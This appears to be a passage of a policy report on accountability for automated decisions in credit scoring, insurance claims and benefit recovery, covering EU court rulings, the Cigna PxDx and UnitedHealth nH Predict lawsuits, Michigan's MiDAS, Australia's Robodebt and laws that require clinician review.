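The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered who makes the decision when a credit agency produces a score and a bank acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known in the case as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

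In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in the borrower's legal protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies.

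The judgment puts accountability on the party that has the information, but it also makes the legal status of a score depend on what somebody else does with it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's account of how banks behave. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, while another has an officer look at each file and lends to a third of the people below it. SCHUFA sends both banks the same score, yet it has probably made a decision about the first bank's customers and not the second's. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score, and the court didn't say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops being the decision.

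### What counts as an explanation

In the Austrian case of Dun & Bradstreet, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good.

CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the court's February 2025 ruling that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a list of every step is sufficient. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court,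 which decides how much she may see. For automated decisions, the ruling settles much of the argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

That approach would help the borrower with the frozen account. If the lender told her that she would have scored 205 without the missed payments, she would know that the bank's letter might get her the loan but that paying down her cards couldn't.

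The Dutch data protection authority published more detailed draft guidance in April 2026. It distinguishes a general explanation, which an organisation should offer before deciding, from a personal one, which it must give on request. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the personal explanation should cover the data used, the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores. The draft gives the example of a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

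PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft ranks models by how easily people can follow them, from small decision trees to opaque models. The regulator thinks no existing technique sufficiently explains the opaque ones. An organisation must work out whether it can explain such a model before using it for automated decisions. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't count, because the explanation may support the answer without showing how the model produced it. For example, the fact that three times three is nine shows that the square root of nine is three, but not how a model reached that answer.

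The Dutch draft guidance takes much the same position on opaque models as the circular that the CFPB withdrew. It isn't final, although the regulator planned to publish it this year. The regulator has shown that it will enforce the rules on automated decisions by fining Uber almost €825 million, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

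But the duty covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A lender with a model it can't explain could ask an officer to review each refusal, and if the review were meaningful, Article 22 would no longer apply. The borrower would get a human decision but might lose her right to an explanation of the score behind it. She would be worse off if the officer didn't understand the score either.

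The EU's AI Act will partly close this gap when its duties on credit scoring start in December 2027, though they exempt systems that detect financial fraud. Lenders will have to assess a scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

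### Who reads the bank's letter

Lending shows that an organisation can give reasons for a decision, and be sued over it, even if no human made it. Returning every application to a loan officer would slow decisions without necessarily making them fairer.

American law doesn't require a lender to correct a decision that was lawful but wrong. But under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer whose lender used automated processing to assess her can get an explanation from a person, give her point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. Somebody has to consider her request, but the lender doesn't have to approve the loan.

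Reviewing refusals only on request can take little staff time. The lender that would need 1,000 hours a year to read every refused file would need only 50 if 5% of those applicants asked for a review. A good refusal notice also helps applicants decide whether to ask, because someone who learns that she was refused over two missed payments knows whether she has an explanation for them. However, PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch respondents didn't know they could ask for a human.

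Finding a gap like South's requires comparing refusals between groups, but American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race except for mortgages. So a car lender that wants to check its model for racial bias usually has to guess each applicant's race from their name and address.

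## Claims processing: human sign-off and wrongful refusals

American lenders may refuse an applicant without any human decision, as long as they give reasons, but many states require a doctor to agree before a health insurer refuses to pay for care as medically unnecessary. Insurance claims are a good test of whether a human signature secures accountability, because these states already require one, and journalists and lawyers have obtained records of what it involved.

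### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former staff of the insurer Cigna. The article described a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the conditions that justified each one. Software checked the procedure and diagnosis on each bill against this list. If the pair wasn't on it, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

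Former employees said the medical directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to submit 50. Cigna's records showed more than 300,000 refusals over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours.

One Cigna medical director refused about 60,000 claims in a month, including one from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

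PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, so Cigna paid many small bills. The expense of a doctor's review had partly protected patients, and that protection disappeared once a doctor could sign 50 refusals in ten seconds. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, after previously paying every claim for the test without review. Its staff estimated that the change would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, and Cigna went ahead. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

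None of this establishes how many of the refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the design of PxDx, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If a plan covers a test for only five conditions, software can check the diagnosis as well as a doctor can. But medical necessity often depends on facts that two billing codes leave out, and a refusal letter signed by a doctor implies that someone has considered those facts.

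### What the court has decided about PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, but denies that it is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that medical directors consider the procedure, the diagnosis, the coverage policy and other basic information before signing a refusal. It also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate.

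The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that its process kept that promise. He found that the plan's wording clearly ruled out leaving the decision to an algorithm "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Drozd also thought that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients allege, could not even oversee the algorithm. Because he was ruling on a request to dismiss the case, he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling settles what the promise means without establishing what Cigna's doctors did.

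The judge dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Their surviving federal claim is that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans, and they want a court order changing how it handles insurance claims. A patient can therefore have a right to a doctor's judgement without having a right to the money, since a doctor who read the whole file might also have refused payment.

Three of the six named patients, including the one the case is named after, could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had refused them through another process, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Their mistake is understandable, because a patient sees only the letter, not which process produced it. By August 2026 two named patients remained, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent 3 million people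 (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026). A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the promise of a physician

Cigna says PxDx reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal leaves the patient with a bill. nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, is used for patients who are still recovering, typically in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. These patients belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, nH Predict compares each patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

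Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate's lawsuit, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of nH Predict, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that his medical records reflect the fractures, that others appealed on his behalf and that his plan did not cover services after the refusal. It denies most of the other allegations or says the company lacks the information to confirm them. UnitedHealth's main defence is that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions.

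In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had written in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. So the families can sue over the lack of a human decision mainly because the insurer promised one. If an insurer removed the promise from next year's documents, it would still have to follow Medicare's rules, but its patients might have no contract claim.

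The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, including those on whether naviHealth designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, what savings UnitedHealth expected, and how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend post-hospital care. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, data and rules.

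For this dispute, the staff records may be more useful than the code. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, a coordinator could say that a 20-day prediction was five days too short, but each such disagreement would count against her. Experiments on automation bias leave out this pressure, since participants don't lose their jobs for disagreeing with the software.

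The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using a new contractor, naviHealth, and a new program, nH Predict, in 2019. That fits the families' account, but because both changes came together, the increase alone can't show that the program caused it. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end coverage, so a family would gain little by looking for one responsible person.

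In the latest ruling, on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The company wanted to add the "filed-rate" defence, under which courts may not second-guess prices that a regulator has approved. The families had objected that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). No court has yet found that nH Predict made the decisions. Humana, which also used the program, faces a similar lawsuit.

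### When the software makes the accusation

Governments have used automation to accuse people of owing them money, which can do more damage than refusing a claim. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Some mismatches arose only because the system spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks when they had no work.

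MiDAS sent each suspect a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone between 2013 and 2015, and concluded that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and concluded that 44% were wrong. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff still played a part in nearly 10,000 of the roughly 44,000 false accusations that the reviews found.

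Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, reassigned the agency's director in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. A 2017 state law now forbids the agency from finding fraud based solely on a discrepancy a computer has identified, and requires an employee to examine the facts independently. People who had lost wages and tax refunds sued the state in 2015, but Michigan's highest court did not confirm until July 2022 that they could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

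Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a similar averaging error. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. A student might have earned AUD 26,000 in six months of full-time work and then claimed benefits for six months. Averaging gave her an income of AUD 1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported none. The government then claimed that she owed it money unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier.

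Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, whereas under Robodebt the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week. As with PxDx, the savings came largely from dropping the work that had made each decision expensive.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at AUD 1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about AUD 751 million from 381,000 of those people. Averaging had no legal basis as proof of a debt, so the government cancelled these debts and refunded the money without working out what each person might have owed. As a result, there is no error rate to compare with Michigan's.

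Accountability came slowly and fell mostly on the state as a whole. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that one woman's debt was invalid, and announced refunds in 2020. The 2021 settlement added AUD 112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another AUD 475 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the service's code of conduct, but those who had left could no longer be punished. The national anti-corruption commission declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

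A careful reviewer could have helped individual people in both places, for example by phoning an employer. But she could not have fixed the averaging, which senior officials had chosen or accepted. Blaming her would have made her a "moral crumple zone", a person held responsible for a system's failure despite having little control over it.

### What appeals reveal about the other refusals

The 90% error rate that posts about the Lokken case often attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

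Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same limitation. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that in 2024 insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for advance approval of care and fully or partly refused 4.1 million, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers reversed about 81% of those. Both rates were almost the same in 2023.

Insurers therefore reversed about 9% of all their refusals. If every reversal corrected an error, the error rate could be anywhere from 9% (if every unappealed refusal was correct) to about 98% (if every one was wrong). The 81% figure can't narrow that range, because appealed refusals are not a random sample. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but someone recovering from a stroke may have an excellent case and be too ill to pursue it. Some reversals also follow new evidence, such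 as a missing scan, so the original refusal may have been reasonable given the file the insurer had.

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of 250 requests refused by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its experts found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should have approved them. That is far below 81%, but at the same rate, more than 500,000 of the refusals in 2024 would have been wrongful. The sample came from a single week in June 2019, before language models were in use, and the rate may have changed since.

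The average may also hide much worse results for particular kinds of care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled nursing facility stays were reversed, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. These rates describe only people who appealed, but when nearly every appeal succeeds, the insurer has a strong reason to recheck a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

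### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

When Cigna was using PxDx, California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Legislators responded to the reports about insurers' software with more detailed rules.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
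| California, SB 1120 | January 2025 | A clinician must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances; AI may not refuse, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas, SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
| Maryland, HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not refuse, delay or modify care, or rely only on data about groups |
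| Nebraska, LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement |

The wording of these laws matters more than their shared aim. Nebraska's would permit a refusal based on a score and a brief look at the file. California's is stricter because it lists what the clinician must consider, including the patient's history, which no one can consider in 1.2 seconds. Arizona's would rule out signing refusals in batches. But as with California's privacy rules and Colorado's statute, none of these laws sets a minimum review time or requires an insurer to measure how many errors its clinicians catch.

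State laws also don't cover many patients. About two-thirds of American workers with job-based insurance are in plans their employers fund themselves, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules. Federal law also overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, as the Lokken families found.

Medicare also requires a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a Medicare Advantage insurer's decision before the insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2024, insurers have also had to base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history and physicians' recommendations. In guidance that February, the agency that runs Medicare said that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer must first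 reassess the patient's condition, which is close to what the Lokken families say UnitedHealth failed to do.

There is little evidence that these rules have reduced refusals. By KFF's count, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 5.8% of requests in 2021, 7.4% in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. The rate rose in 2024, the first year of the stricter federal rules. This is a weak test, because the mix of services that need approval changes from year to year, and refusals might have risen further without the rules. The total also includes both wrongful and correct refusals, so a change in it doesn't show which kind changed. Repeating the inspector general's random sample each year would be a much better test and would cost little compared with the care at stake.

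### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Original Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required approval in advance. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the government began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Providers who don't request approval in advance face a review before Medicare pays.

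Software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. That clinician works for the company doing the review, which has a reason to refuse because it earns a share of the spending its reviews prevent. If its share were 15%, it would earn $900 from refusing a $6,000 procedure, provided the refusal stood, and nothing from approving it.

To protect against this, Medicare adjusts the companies' payments in the pilot for their performance and can audit their decisions. Providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and patients can still appeal as usual. But resubmission helps only patients whose doctors have the time and staff to persist, and a company paid for the spending it prevents gains most from wrongful refusals that nobody contests. Medicare could remove that incentive by paying a flat fee for each review and charging the company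 for every wrongful refusal found in a random sample. The clinician's signature would then matter less, because the company would lose money if she signed without reading.

### Insurance claims and benefits under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not claims handling. Unless another entry on the list applies, a private health insurer in Europe could therefore face the Act's heaviest duties for software that sets a customer's premium but not for software that recommends refusing to cover her operation. This is hard to justify from the patient's point of view, because a refusal may damage her health, which is worse than paying a higher premium.

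The entry on public benefits is wider. It covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Because it includes reclaiming benefits, it covers the kind of decision made under Robodebt.

However, the Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that carries out rules written entirely by people. Dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule, and matching a procedure with a list of diagnoses probably is too. A program like nH Predict, which predicts a patient's needs from other patients' records, is much more likely to count as AI. The Act could therefore cover programs like nH Predict but not the two simpler programs, which affected hundreds of thousands of people.

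Article 22 of the GDPR fits these cases better, because it applies to solely automated decisions however simple the software is. It would cover a debt that a program raised by averaging, if no official had examined it. It would cover a system like PxDx only if a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds has taken no real part in them.
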